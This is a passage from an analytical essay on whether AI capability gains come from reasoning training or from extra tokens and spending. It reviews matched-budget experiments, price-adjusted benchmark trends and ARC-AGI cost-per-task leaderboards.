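Outsiders don't know whether 3.5 was the base for 3.7, but Ord points out that his conclusion would probably be stronger if it wasn't. If Anthropic had also improved the underlying model in other ways, those improvements would account for some of the gain at the same number of tokens, and reasoning training would account for even less of it.

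The straight line is a weaker assumption. Even without thinking, 3.7 wrote longer answers on average than 3.5, so Ord had to extend the line to the left of his data to compare them at the same length. Scores can't fall below zero, and a curve that flattens out near the bottom would put 3.7 higher at short lengths than a straight line does, which would increase the gain at equal tokens. Ord acknowledges that the straight line exaggerates the split on mock AIME, where the old model scored close to zero, but he found that the gain from more tokens stayed substantially larger than the gain at equal tokens with every S-shaped curve he fitted.

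All the tests in the table are in mathematics or science and have answers that are easy to check. On a wider set of benchmarks, Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning on about 10% of them, and a gain of more than five points on most of the others. Reasoning models were barely better at guessing where a photograph was taken, or at creative writing. The split between gains from training and gains from longer outputs could be quite different for such tasks.

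Even with perfect data, the gain credited to training could depend on whether training or extra tokens are added first. Ord measures the gain from training at the length of 3.5's answers, then the gain from giving more tokens to the model that has had that training. Someone could instead give 3.5 about 30 times as many tokens first and then add the training. On MATH, if the extra tokens did nothing for 3.5, training would account for all 34 points at the larger budget. If 3.5 could use them to gain 20 points, training would account for 14.

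So there is no single correct way to divide the gain between reasoning training and the extra tokens. Ord's conclusion about cost holds regardless, since users need the extra tokens to get the higher score. But his figures don't show that reasoning training adds only 4 to 9 points at every token budget. To measure what it adds at a large budget, researchers have to test the non-reasoning model with a method that lets it make good use of that many tokens.

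### What matched-budget experiments found

Thinking can make a model's answers worse when the token budget is small. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model, which had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, with and without thinking. To suppress the thinking, they filled in that part of the answer with a sentence saying that the model had finished thinking. When either version reached the token limit, they forced it to give a final answer.

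With about 700 tokens per question on a 2023 American mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. At around 3,500 tokens, the model usually did better with thinking on a single attempt, but it did better without thinking when only one of two or more attempts had to be correct.

This comparison uses one trained model in two ways, so it can't show what the training added. Ma and colleagues also ran an ordinary model with the same architecture to test that. Even with its thinking suppressed, the reasoning model did much better than the ordinary one on harder mathematics and on coding, though they didn't match the number of tokens in this part of the study.

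The damage at small budgets comes mostly from running out of room. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, gave a small Qwen3 model the same cap with thinking on and off. On school-level word problems with a cap of 512 tokens, it scored 56.9% with thinking and 93.1% without. Only 37.4% of the thinking answers finished in time, and 99.0% of those were correct. Of the answers that the cap cut off, 31.8% were correct. Weighting the two groups by their size gives the overall score:

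0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% ≈ 56.9%

The questions with short reasoning were probably easier, so a higher cap would not have made all the other answers correct. Still, the low score reflects the cap much more than poor reasoning. On competition mathematics, the version without thinking scored higher even at 2,048 tokens, with 68.4% against 54.8%. On school problems with the small cap, larger models in the same family lost more accuracy because they wrote longer chains of reasoning.

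A comparison at a single token budget can show that thinking helps a model or that it hurts, depending on the budget. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) evaluated a model on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. The model scored 68.9% without thinking. With thinking, it scored 61.6% at a limit of about 1,000 tokens, 72.3% at 4,000 and 76.0% at 16,000.

At large token budgets, the comparison depends on how hard the problems are. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 against V3, its non-reasoning counterpart. They gave the non-thinking versions the same total number of tokens as the thinking versions, spread over repeated attempts, and reported pass@k. The two kinds of model did about equally well on a standard set of 500 MATH problems. The reasoning models were ahead on the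 2024 AIME and further ahead on the 2025 exam.

The gap may have widened because reasoning helps more on hard problems, or because the models had seen more of the older problems in training, which would have made up for weaker reasoning. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, so the newer exam may not have been harder.

To avoid the question of what the models had seen before, Shojaee and colleagues used puzzles of adjustable size, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better, often with fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models had a clear advantage, and on large ones both kinds failed completely. The advantage on medium-sized puzzles held even under pass@k, which favors models that make many attempts because it gives credit if any attempt is correct.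 This suggests that reasoning training adds something that repeated guessing doesn't.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that conventional models came close to the best reasoning model on two other tests, GPQA and a test of spatial reasoning, when each question was scored on the best of five attempts. Picking the best attempt requires a way to recognise it, so these scores reflect what a model can produce more than what a user would get.

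A model classed as non-reasoning may still be able to reason if its answer is started for it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (October 2026) tested Olmo-3-7B, a small model with public training data, before it had any reinforcement learning. When they supplied only the first two tokens of its answer, which together made up a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", its accuracy on MATH problems rose from 42% to 78%. A version with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

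The average answer also grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but that doesn't explain the gain. When Wang and colleagues cut all the answers off at the same length, the version with the fixed opening scored higher at every budget from 1,000 tokens up. Some other openings led to answers about twice as long, yet the model scored lower with them than it did with no help. Reinforcement learning had raised the probability of the useful opening from 14% to 65%.

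Olmo could do this because its developers had already trained it on written-out reasoning, and 83% of those synthetic examples began with "Okay". A model from 2025 or 2026 that is called a "base model" may therefore already have had a good deal of reasoning training. Comparing it with its reinforcement-learning version will understate how much models have improved since 2023, even at the same number of tokens.

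### Whether further training raises the whole curve

Ord's split covers only the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. For the trend since then, the key question is whether more reinforcement learning keeps improving models at the same number of tokens. Ord has argued that it does so very inefficiently, and his main evidence is again the chart from OpenAI's announcement of o1.

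Epoch AI's reply describes the chart's two panels. In one, accuracy rises from 20% to 80% as inference compute increases 100-fold. In the other, compute for reinforcement learning increases by about the same factor, but accuracy rises only from around 33% to around 66%. Ord read the slope of the training panel as half that of the inference panel. On that reading, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times more compute. He also checked the figure against o3's training curve and comparisons between later OpenAI models, which were broadly consistent with it.

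The number depends on how one reads the chart. A 33-point rise over a 100-fold increase in compute is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate the 60-point climb would take about 4,300 times more compute. The ratio also compares only amounts of compute, so it doesn't by itself make training a poor investment. Reinforcement learning started as a very small part of the training cost, so, as Ord notes, a developer could initially expand it 10- or 100-fold before doubling the total.

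Epoch AI accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but thinks the 10,000 figure is based on little data. The chart has no numbers on its compute axes and only a few points to estimate a slope from. The slope also varies a great deal between training methods. In one study of how reinforcement learning scales, an improved method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, although at much lower levels of compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient early on, when it was a small part of the cost. Epoch AI expects that better methods and practice problems have improved the returns since then.

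Another reason for caution favours Ord's argument. If o1's answers grew longer during training, as R1's did, some of the rise in the training panel came from extra inference. The gain from training at a fixed number of tokens would be smaller than the rise shown in the panel.

The best way to settle this is to test one model at several points in its training. Ord noted that outsiders usually can't do this, because successive public models differ in many other ways. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides such a test for Beam, a new open model. The company compared a version from before reinforcement learning with three from during and after it, at several effort settings, on a software engineering benchmark called DeepSWE.

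Reinforcement learning raised Beam's scores at similar answer lengths, and Beam could match its earlier scores with fewer tokens. Its scores also kept rising up to larger token budgets than before. At one high effort setting, Beam solved 35% of the tasks when the training run was 79% complete and 41% at the end. Because scores rose even at similar answer lengths, a split like Ord's would assign only part of the improvement to longer answers.

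Reflection AI trained Beam to keep its solutions short. Among equally correct solutions, it rewarded shorter ones more, and an attempt that used up its budget earned nothing for correctness. A developer that rewards only the right answer has less reason to expect the same saving in tokens. Reflection AI also introduced harder programming tasks between the last two versions, which may explain some of the rise from 35% to 41%. That would fit Epoch AI's argument that better practice problems improve the returns to training. Because Beam had already learned from examples of reasoning before this stage, the comparison is better evidence of progress between reasoning models than of the original step from GPT-4o to o1.

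Successive public models also show a fall in token use. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on FrontierMath with 5 million output tokens instead of 43 million, an 8.6-fold reduction in eight months. At a steady pace, that would be about 25-fold a year, or 1.4 factors of ten. This is the ratio *g*/*b* in the earlier toy model, with tokens in place of dollars.

But this pair probably overstates the general rate. o4-mini was running at high effort, where each extra point tends to take the most tokens, while GPT-5.2 was at low effort, where extra points take few. Comparing the high-effort end of an old curve with the low-effort end of a new one gives a wide horizontal gap. GPT-5.2 also costs far more per token, which suggests that it is a larger model and that reinforcement learning doesn't explain all of the improvement. Anthropic also made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Claude 3.7 Sonnet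 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI adds that models' ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning appears to be growing exponentially, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be driving this.

These results make it hard to argue that progress since 2024 has come only from longer answers. They don't show that progress at a fixed number of tokens has sped up, because showing that would also require a rate from before o1. The early part of the ECI trend, about 8 points a year, is a rough substitute, since models then wrote fairly short answers and gained little from longer ones. Getting a matching figure for later years would require running each new record model at the same token budget on many benchmarks. The choice of budget would matter a lot, because a thinking model may not finish within a few hundred tokens, and a model from 2023 couldn't make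 good use of most of a 50,000-token budget.

### Why a token is an imperfect unit

The arithmetic needed to generate a token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters (internal numbers) the model uses for that token. Beam has 501 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for any one token. A model that used 230 billion per token would do about ten times as much arithmetic to write an answer of the same length.

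Larger models also tend to need fewer tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, groups models by training compute. To reach the same score on a test of reasoning over long documents, models in one group needed about ten times as many tokens as models with roughly ten times more training compute. A fixed-token comparison counts this as a large advantage for the larger models but ignores their higher cost per token. In the FrontierMath example, the number of tokens fell more than eightfold but the cost only about threefold.

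Token counts are also noisy. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, the same model often used very different numbers of tokens on repeated runs of the same question, even when every answer was correct. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so identical answers can have different counts.

Token use is easy to undercount when a system makes parallel attempts. If it writes 64 answers of 1,000 tokens each and returns the best, the user sees 1,000 tokens, but the system has generated 64,000. The user may not wait any longer either, since the attempts can run at the same time. Ma and colleagues found that parallel attempts without thinking could match or beat a single long chain of thought in as little as a ninth of the time. On theorem proving, where a computer could check each attempt, the parallel attempts sometimes used a quarter as many tokens in total. Without a way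 to stop early or to choose well, though, many short attempts can easily use more tokens than one long one. A fair token count has to include every attempt and any tokens used to choose between them.

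## Comparing scores at the same price

Comparing models at the same price avoids some of the problems with counting tokens. The most detailed comparison of this kind is *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026), an MIT study in which Gundlach and colleagues worked out what it cost to run three tests on dozens of models.

They found that scores on GPQA Diamond rose about half as fast at a fixed price as they did when price was ignored. On SWE-bench Verified and the mock AIME, fixing the price made much less difference. But their data begin in April 2024, the month in which Epoch AI places the acceleration of its index. The study therefore has no earlier rate to compare with, so it can't show that the acceleration disappears at a fixed price.

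### Rebuilding the old prices

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists their current prices on its site. Gundlach and colleagues collected earlier prices, from April 2024 to November 2025, from Internet Archive copies of its pages. For each model, they used the lowest price that any provider charged. Epoch AI had already published scores and token counts for the three tests, so the researchers multiplied the token counts by the prices to get the cost of running each test once.

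A model whose price fell appears in the data more than once, with the same score but a lower price each time. The GPQA data have 138 points from 93 models, while the SWE-bench data have only 21 points from 19 models. Gundlach and colleagues left out price increases, which generally happened because a cheap provider had stopped offering an old model.

Cached tokens are few and cheap enough to ignore on GPQA, but they make up a significant part of the cost on SWE-bench. The archive has no record of past cache prices, so the study applies current ones to every date. This is probably a small problem, since companies rarely change the price of a proprietary model after its release. Gundlach and colleagues found only one such change in their data.

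### Adding price to the trend

For each test, they fitted two formulas to the data:

logit(score) = a + g × time

logit(score) = a + g × time + b × log₁₀(price)

The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It stretches out scores near 0% and 100%, where there is little room left to move. Scores of 50%, 73% and 88% have logits of 0, 1 and 2. Price is the cost of one full run of the test. As in the earlier toy model, *g* is the yearly gain and *b* is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in price.

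These regressions are nested, because the first is the second with *b* set to zero. In the first, *g* is the yearly rise in scores from all causes, including a drift towards more expensive models. In the second, *g* is the yearly rise among models that cost the same to run. If *g* is smaller in the second regression, part of the original trend was associated with higher spending.

Gundlach and colleagues' main sample consists of models that were on the Pareto frontier when they appeared, meaning no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price. The table gives *g* for this sample in logits per year, with standard errors in brackets.

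| Test | Data points | *g* ignoring price | *g* at a fixed price | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 1.30 (0.22) | 0.68 (0.055) | 48% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.10 (0.57) | 0.89 (0.33) | 19% |
| Mock AIME | 42 | 2.60 (0.63) | 2.20 (0.21) | 15% |

At 1.30 logits per year, a GPQA score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year, while at 0.68 it would rise to 66%. The same calculation for the mock AIME gives 93% and 90%, which are nearly the same.

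It's tempting to conclude that money matters more on GPQA than on the AIME, but the price coefficients point the other way. A tenfold increase in price went with a gain of 0.57 logits on GPQA, 0.73 on SWE-bench and 1.50 on the AIME. The reduction in *g* also depends on how quickly prices rose within the sample:

reduction in *g* = b × yearly rise in log₁₀(price)

For GPQA the reduction is 0.62, so the price of a run must have risen roughly 12-fold a year. On the other two tests it only about doubled each year. These figures assume base-10 logarithms, the base that makes the study's tables consistent with each other. GPQA stands out because the sampled models became so much more expensive to run on it. If AIME prices had risen as fast, the adjustment there would have been very large.

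Using every model, not just the Pareto sample, gives a similar result for GPQA, where *g* falls from 0.96 to 0.59. On the AIME, *g* falls from 2.60 to 2.00, a somewhat bigger reduction than in the Pareto sample. On SWE-bench, it falls only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.81.

### Putting a cap on the price

Gundlach and colleagues also tried a simpler method that, unlike regression, doesn't assume a shape for the relationship between score and price. They capped the cost of a run, discarded every model above the cap, and tracked the best remaining score over time.

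On GPQA, progress under these caps flattened, and was slower at lower price levels. On SWE-bench and the AIME, the best score grew at a similar rate whatever the budget. In one AIME example, a model costing $0.10 to run matched what a $1.00 model had achieved about three months earlier. That pace can't be typical, since a tenfold fall in price every three months would compound to 10,000-fold a year, far above anything else in the study.

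Both methods identify the same test as the outlier, but they use the same data, so they aren't independent. The difference may arise because GPQA depends more on scientific knowledge. Large models tend to contain more of this knowledge and cost more per token, whereas developers can train a small model to reason well about school competition problems. This is a guess that the study doesn't test.

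Later models suggest that the GPQA plateau was temporary. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that GPT-5.6 Luna could match, for $0.0004 a question, a GPQA score that had cost $0.30 a question in early 2025. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on the same research, puts that score at about 81%. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a full run at the lower price costs about 8 cents. Eight cents is also the median price among the models in the MIT study's Pareto sample, so it is a fairly tight price cap.

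### How much weight the estimates can bear

Gundlach and colleagues report that the frontier trend on GPQA is 48% higher than the price-adjusted one. The two trends come from different groups of models, so the gap doesn't reflect price alone. The frontier trend, 1.00 logits a year, comes from the seven models that set a new GPQA record, with no adjustment for price. The price-adjusted trend, 0.68, comes from the 53 Pareto points. Because 0.68 is also 48% below 1.30, the two comparisons are easy to confuse.

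The ratio between the two trends is interesting because headlines report records, while a customer with a fixed budget cares about what that budget buys. But part of the gap comes from the choice of models. The unadjusted trend is 91% faster than the price-adjusted one within the Pareto sample, but *g* is 1.00 with or without the adjustment within the record-setting group. The published figures for the other tests, 12% for SWE-bench and 14% for the AIME, have the same problem.

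The result for the seven record-setters is not reliable evidence that spending explains little, even though it seems to support that view.

 

Date alone accounts for 97% of the variation among those seven scores, which leaves almost none for price to explain. Price and date also rose together, and seven points are too few to separate their effects. On the AIME, the same regression on five record-setters gives a price coefficient of −1.5, which would mean that paying more makes models worse at mathematics. This result is a sign that the regression has too little data.

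The price coefficient from the larger Pareto sample allows a rough cross-check. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the cost of running the record-holder on their three tests rose roughly 3- to 18-fold a year. At 0.57 logits per tenfold increase, that would account for 0.27 to 0.72 of the 1.00 logits that GPQA records gained each year. Progress at a fixed price would then be 0.3 to 0.7 logits a year, which is consistent with the Pareto estimate but doesn't narrow it much.

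The reduction in *g* is large compared with the uncertainty in the original trend only on GPQA. On the AIME, the reduction is 0.40 and the standard error of the original trend is 0.63. On SWE-bench, the 13 data points don't establish that scores rose over time even before any adjustment, so they can't show how much of a rise came from price. Counting a model again whenever its price changes may also make the standard errors too small, because the repeated points share one score.

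The best models are also close to GPQA's ceiling. The logit helps with this, but on that scale a rise from 90% to 95% is as large as a rise from 50% to 68%, so a few ambiguous or wrongly marked questions can have a big effect on the trend at the top. If such questions lower the most expensive models' scores, the measured benefit of spending more will be too small.

Training data could bias the results in the opposite direction. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a price index for AI services and checked the benchmarks behind it. In one test, six of the nine benchmarks he could check behaved differently for older and newer models, which is consistent with newer models having seen the questions during training. A cheap model that has memorised some answers scores higher at the same price, and a regression counts the higher score as progress.

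### Cheaper scores and more expensive records

Gundlach and colleagues also reversed the regression, predicting the price of a run from its score and date, to estimate how fast the price of a fixed score falls. For models on the Pareto frontier, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA, 11.7-fold on the AIME and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench, which they summarize as 5 to 10 times a year. The 90% interval for SWE-bench runs from 0.7 to 32, so it does not rule out a rise in price.

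Dividing *g* by *b* from the earlier regressions should give the same quantity, but it gives about 16-fold for GPQA, 30-fold for the AIME and 17-fold for SWE-bench. Neither calculation contains a mistake. They differ because one treats the scatter in the data as noise in prices and the other as noise in scores, and with data this scattered the choice matters a lot. If both prices and scores are noisy, the true rate probably lies between the two estimates, and the published 5 to 10 is on the low side.

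The average also combines very different rates at different levels of performance. Prices fell 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA scores, but only 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. Among models scoring 40% to 60%, proprietary models suddenly became much cheaper while open models did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect this reflects competition more than better technology.

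They looked at open models separately to isolate the effect of technology on price. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, so providers shouldn't be able to charge much more than it costs them. On the Pareto frontier for open models, the price of a fixed score fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA and 4.7-fold a year on the AIME. Hardware also got about 30% cheaper each year. After adjusting for that, the price still fell about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

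This factor depends heavily on the Pareto restriction. With all open models included, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA is 0.85, which would mean that algorithms got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues argue that developers also design models for speed or for other abilities, so a model that is poor value on GPQA isn't necessarily a step backwards. That seems fair, but it means the factor of 3 is an estimate for the best-value models, not for open models in general.

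Some of the improvement comes from extra spending on training. A developer can lower inference costs by training a small model for longer than usual or teaching it from a larger model's outputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting inference compute tenfold this way takes between 10 and 100 times more training compute. The paper also finds that, after removing the effect of hardware, inference prices have fallen at close to the rate at which pre-training has become more efficient. This makes a factor of about 3 more believable, although customers still benefit from extra training spending that doesn't appear on their bills.

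Setting records became more expensive even as matching old scores became cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the increase to larger models and longer reasoning. Across all the models in their data, not just the record-holders, the cost of a run stayed flat or rose. On SWE-bench, the average cost grew only about 1.1-fold a year, but some models cost thousands of dollars per run.

They also point out that expensive inference can slow research, because reinforcement learning uses so much of it.

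### The missing years before April 2024

To find out whether progress at a fixed price sped up, someone would have to fit a formula with a possible change of slope:

score = a + g × time + h × (years since April 2024) + b × log₁₀(price)

The bracket is zero for anything released before that date. *g* is the old rate at a constant price and *h* is the amount by which the rate rose, so *h* is the acceleration that remains after the adjustment. Every point in the MIT data comes after the break, so time and years since April 2024 differ only by a constant, and no method can separate *g* from *h*. Epoch AI puts the break in METR's time horizon later, in October 2024, but six months of earlier data would still be a very short baseline.

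One might try to address this by using the earlier rates from the ECI. The index rose by about 8 points a year before the break and 15 after it. If only 52% of the later rate remained at a fixed price, as in the GPQA Pareto sample, it would fall to 7.8 points a year and the acceleration would disappear. With the ratios from SWE-bench and the AIME, the later rate would fall to about 12 or 13 points a year, and more than half of the acceleration would remain.

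None of these numbers is a good estimate. The ECI has a different scale from a logit, and its frontier consists of record-holders, for which the MIT regressions provide very little evidence. The early rate of 8 points a year also needs adjusting, because GPT-4 cost far more to run than GPT-3.5 and part of the gain came from that higher price. If the early rate at a fixed price was only 5 or 6 points a year, some acceleration would remain even after the GPQA correction. The calculation mainly shows how much the conclusion depends on a number that the study doesn't have.

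Some of the missing data are available. Epoch AI has scores going back to 2023 and earlier. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) lists prices since GPT-3 in 2020, when a million tokens cost $60, and places a break in the price trend in May 2024, close to the break in the ECI. However, its prices are per token, so they don't measure the cost of an answer.

The number of tokens that older models used on each test is harder to find. Researchers could rerun the models that are still available. A rough estimate might be enough for the rest, because those models wrote fairly short answers and a twofold error would matter little when prices differ a hundredfold. The tests are a bigger obstacle. Models from 2023 scored close to zero on competition mathematics, so the AIME can't be used to measure how fast they were improving, and other tests from that time are too easy for the models of 2026. A combined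 index such as the ECI would probably have to replace any single test. The formula should also allow *b* to differ before and after the break.

Zhu's data can't provide a baseline either. His price data start in February 2024, only two months before the MIT study's, and his main results cover January 2025 to July 2026. His token counts come from a single measurement in mid-2026, which he applied to all the earlier months.

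The closest thing to a comparison at the same price is Epoch AI's work on the price of a fixed score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) measures the cost of reaching given scores on five tests since 2023, and puts the average fall at 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye add that coarser evidence suggests a similar rate since November 2021. If that is right, the ratio *g*/*b* did not change much in 2024, which is compatible with two explanations. If *b* was constant, *g* was too, and the faster rise in raw scores came from spending. But if reasoning training made extra tokens more valuable, *b* went up, and *g* must have gone up with it to keep the ratio steady.

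Roodman and Bye have published their data and code, and two of the five tests, GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME, are also in the MIT study. They looked for the lowest price for each score at each date. Looking instead for the best score at each price would give a fixed-price trend that begins before April 2024, though it would have only about a year of data before that date, covering few models.

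## Reading leaderboards that show cost beside score

A few leaderboards publish the cost of each score, so anyone can read the best result at a given price off a chart. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, keeps one, and Artificial Analysis keeps another for its own index of benchmarks. These leaderboards have too little data from before 2024 to measure acceleration, but they do show whether each advance improved the score at the same price or only at a higher one.

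### How a frontier moves

These charts usually put the cost per task on the horizontal axis, on a logarithmic scale, and the score on the vertical axis. Here are five invented models:

| Model | Cost per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | $0.05 | 40% |
| B | $0.20 | 55% |
| C | $0.50 | 50% |
| D | $1.00 | 70% |
| E | $4.00 | 68% |

B scores higher than C and costs less, so B dominates C. D dominates E in the same way. Nobody who cares only about this test has a reason to buy C or E. The remaining models, A, B and D, form the Pareto frontier. A is on the frontier despite having the lowest score in the table, because no other model scores higher at the same cost or less.

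Suppose a company releases a model that scores 80%. If it costs $1 per task, the frontier has moved up, and people already paying $1 get ten more points for the same money. If it costs $20, the frontier has only extended to the right, and people who can spend less than $20 per task get nothing new. The record is 80% in both cases, so readers can't distinguish them by score alone. Suppose instead that the new model matches D's 70% for $0.10. The frontier has moved left and people using D can save 90%, but this improvement wouldn't appear in a list of record scores.

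Affordable capability is the best score available at or below a chosen cost. On the chart, it is the highest point on or to the left of a vertical line at that cost. For the original five models, it is 70% at $1. The new $1 model raises it to 80%, while the new $20 model leaves it at 70%. A model that lowers the cost of a given score often also raises the best score available on a given budget. For example, a model that scores 70% at $0.10 raises the best score available for $0.20 from 55% to 70%. A model that only extends the chart to higher costs does not improve the scores available on the old budgets.

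### ARC-AGI-1, from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's record and made cost a required part of every result. An early version, o3-preview, scored 75.7% with six attempts at each puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computing went to more attempts, not longer reasoning. The second run used about 172 times as much computing for 11.8 more points, or roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. On a chart with cost on the horizontal axis, it extends the model's curve to the right.

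The cost of that run is hard to state because OpenAI had set no price for o3 at the time. Simon Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) gives a first figure of $6,677 for 400 puzzles at six attempts each, or about $17 per puzzle. Multiplying by 172 gives the widely quoted $3,000 per puzzle for the larger run. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reports that the estimate rose to perhaps $30,000. In December 2025 ARC Prize switched again, to o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens, which puts the cost at $4,560.

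The token counts stayed the same throughout. One row of the table seems to show a cost from before the last update, because it lists $66,772, while 111 million tokens at $80 per million cost $8,880. No customer ever paid these prices for o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains that the o3 OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model.

The table below follows the puzzle scores from there. The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The figures for the two Gemini 3 systems come from a forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The Gemini 3.1 Pro figures come from ARC Prize's announcement, quoted in Zvi's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

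| Date | System | Cost per task | Score | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 6 attempts | $26 | 75.7% | Right |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 attempts | $4,560 | 87.5% | Right |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | $0.51 | 65.7% | New point at the cheap end |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | $0.49 | 75% | Up |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | about $44, presumed | 87.5% | Left |
| Early 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | $0.52 | 98% | Up and left |

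GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think did not set record scores. Grok 4, from xAI, scored slightly higher than GPT-5, at about 68%, but cost about twice as much, so neither model was better on both score and cost. Gemini 3 Pro then scored nine points higher than GPT-5 at nearly the same price. It also roughly matched the cheaper o3-preview run for about a fiftieth of the cost. Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, equalled the expensive o3-preview run for about a hundredth of the cost.

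Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the expensive o3-preview run by more than ten points for 52 cents. That is about 8,800 times cheaper using ARC Prize's latest price for o3-preview, 5,800 times using $3,000 and 58,000 times using $30,000. Comparing scores at a fixed price avoids this uncertainty because it doesn't use o3's price. At 52 cents, the best score in the table was 65.7% in August 2025, 75% in November and 98% in early 2026. The best score at any price rose from 87.5% to 98%, so the gap between the two closed on this test within about half a year.

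When scores are close to the maximum, the only visible progress would be lower cost. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models released between June and November 2026 all score exactly 98.5%, and the list has no cost column, so it can't show whether any of them cost less to run than the others.

ARC-AGI-1 also can't show whether progress at a fixed price has sped up. Scores on a single test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so they can rise slowly and then quickly even if ability improves steadily. This could explain why general language models took from 2020 to 2024 to get from 0% to 5%, while the score achievable for 50 cents rose 32 points in half a year.

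Familiarity with the puzzles may also account for some of the rise. OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour codes in its reasoning without being told that these were ARC puzzles. The foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, but couldn't say how much this helped.

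Cheap specialised programs also make these leaderboards harder to interpret. When o3-preview scored 75.7% at $26 a puzzle, a large ensemble of low-compute entries to ARC Prize's own contest could already score 81% on a private set, though those programs could do little else. Whether they belong on the frontier depends on whether the chart is meant to show the cost of solving these puzzles or of general ability.

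### ARC-AGI-2

The second set of puzzles is harder for AI, though the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), reports that at least two untrained members of the public solved each one. At the end of 2025, the frontier included four systems. The winning contest entry scored 24% for $0.20 a task, Gemini 3 Pro 31% for $0.81, and Claude Opus 4.5 37.6% for $2.20. A system from the company Poetiq, at the far right, scored 54% for about $30. The contest entry ran on a different private set from the others, so its position is approximate.

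Poetiq ran Gemini 3 Pro inside a refinement loop, software that has a model propose a solution, checks it and asks for a better one until the answer fits the examples. The loop added 23 points for about 38 times the cost, or 15 points per tenfold increase in cost. A few months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% for $0.96, 46 points more than its predecessor for 15 cents more. It scored higher at lower cost than Poetiq's system, Opus 4.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports a score of 69.2% for Opus 4.6 at high effort. On a budget of $1, the best score from a general model rose from 31% to 77%.

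ARC Prize had predicted that developers would build refinement into their commercial models. The published scores don't show whether Google did so, but if it did, the expensive system was an early version of what the cheap model later did by itself. Either way, this extension to the right was a poor guide to what the same score would cost by the spring.

Extra effort helped much less near the top of the range. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high effort and 90.4% at maximum effort. Both settings scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so if the maximum setting used more tokens there, as one would expect, the customer paid more for the same score. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, but ARC Prize's list of results gives no cost for it, so the cost could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

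### Holding the surrounding software fixed

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so a score of 60% doesn't mean the model won 60% of the games. Because a game takes many moves, a program called a harness has to run between the model and the game. It sends the model each new screen and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays visible.

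In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two harnesses, with costs given for a whole run. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
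|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
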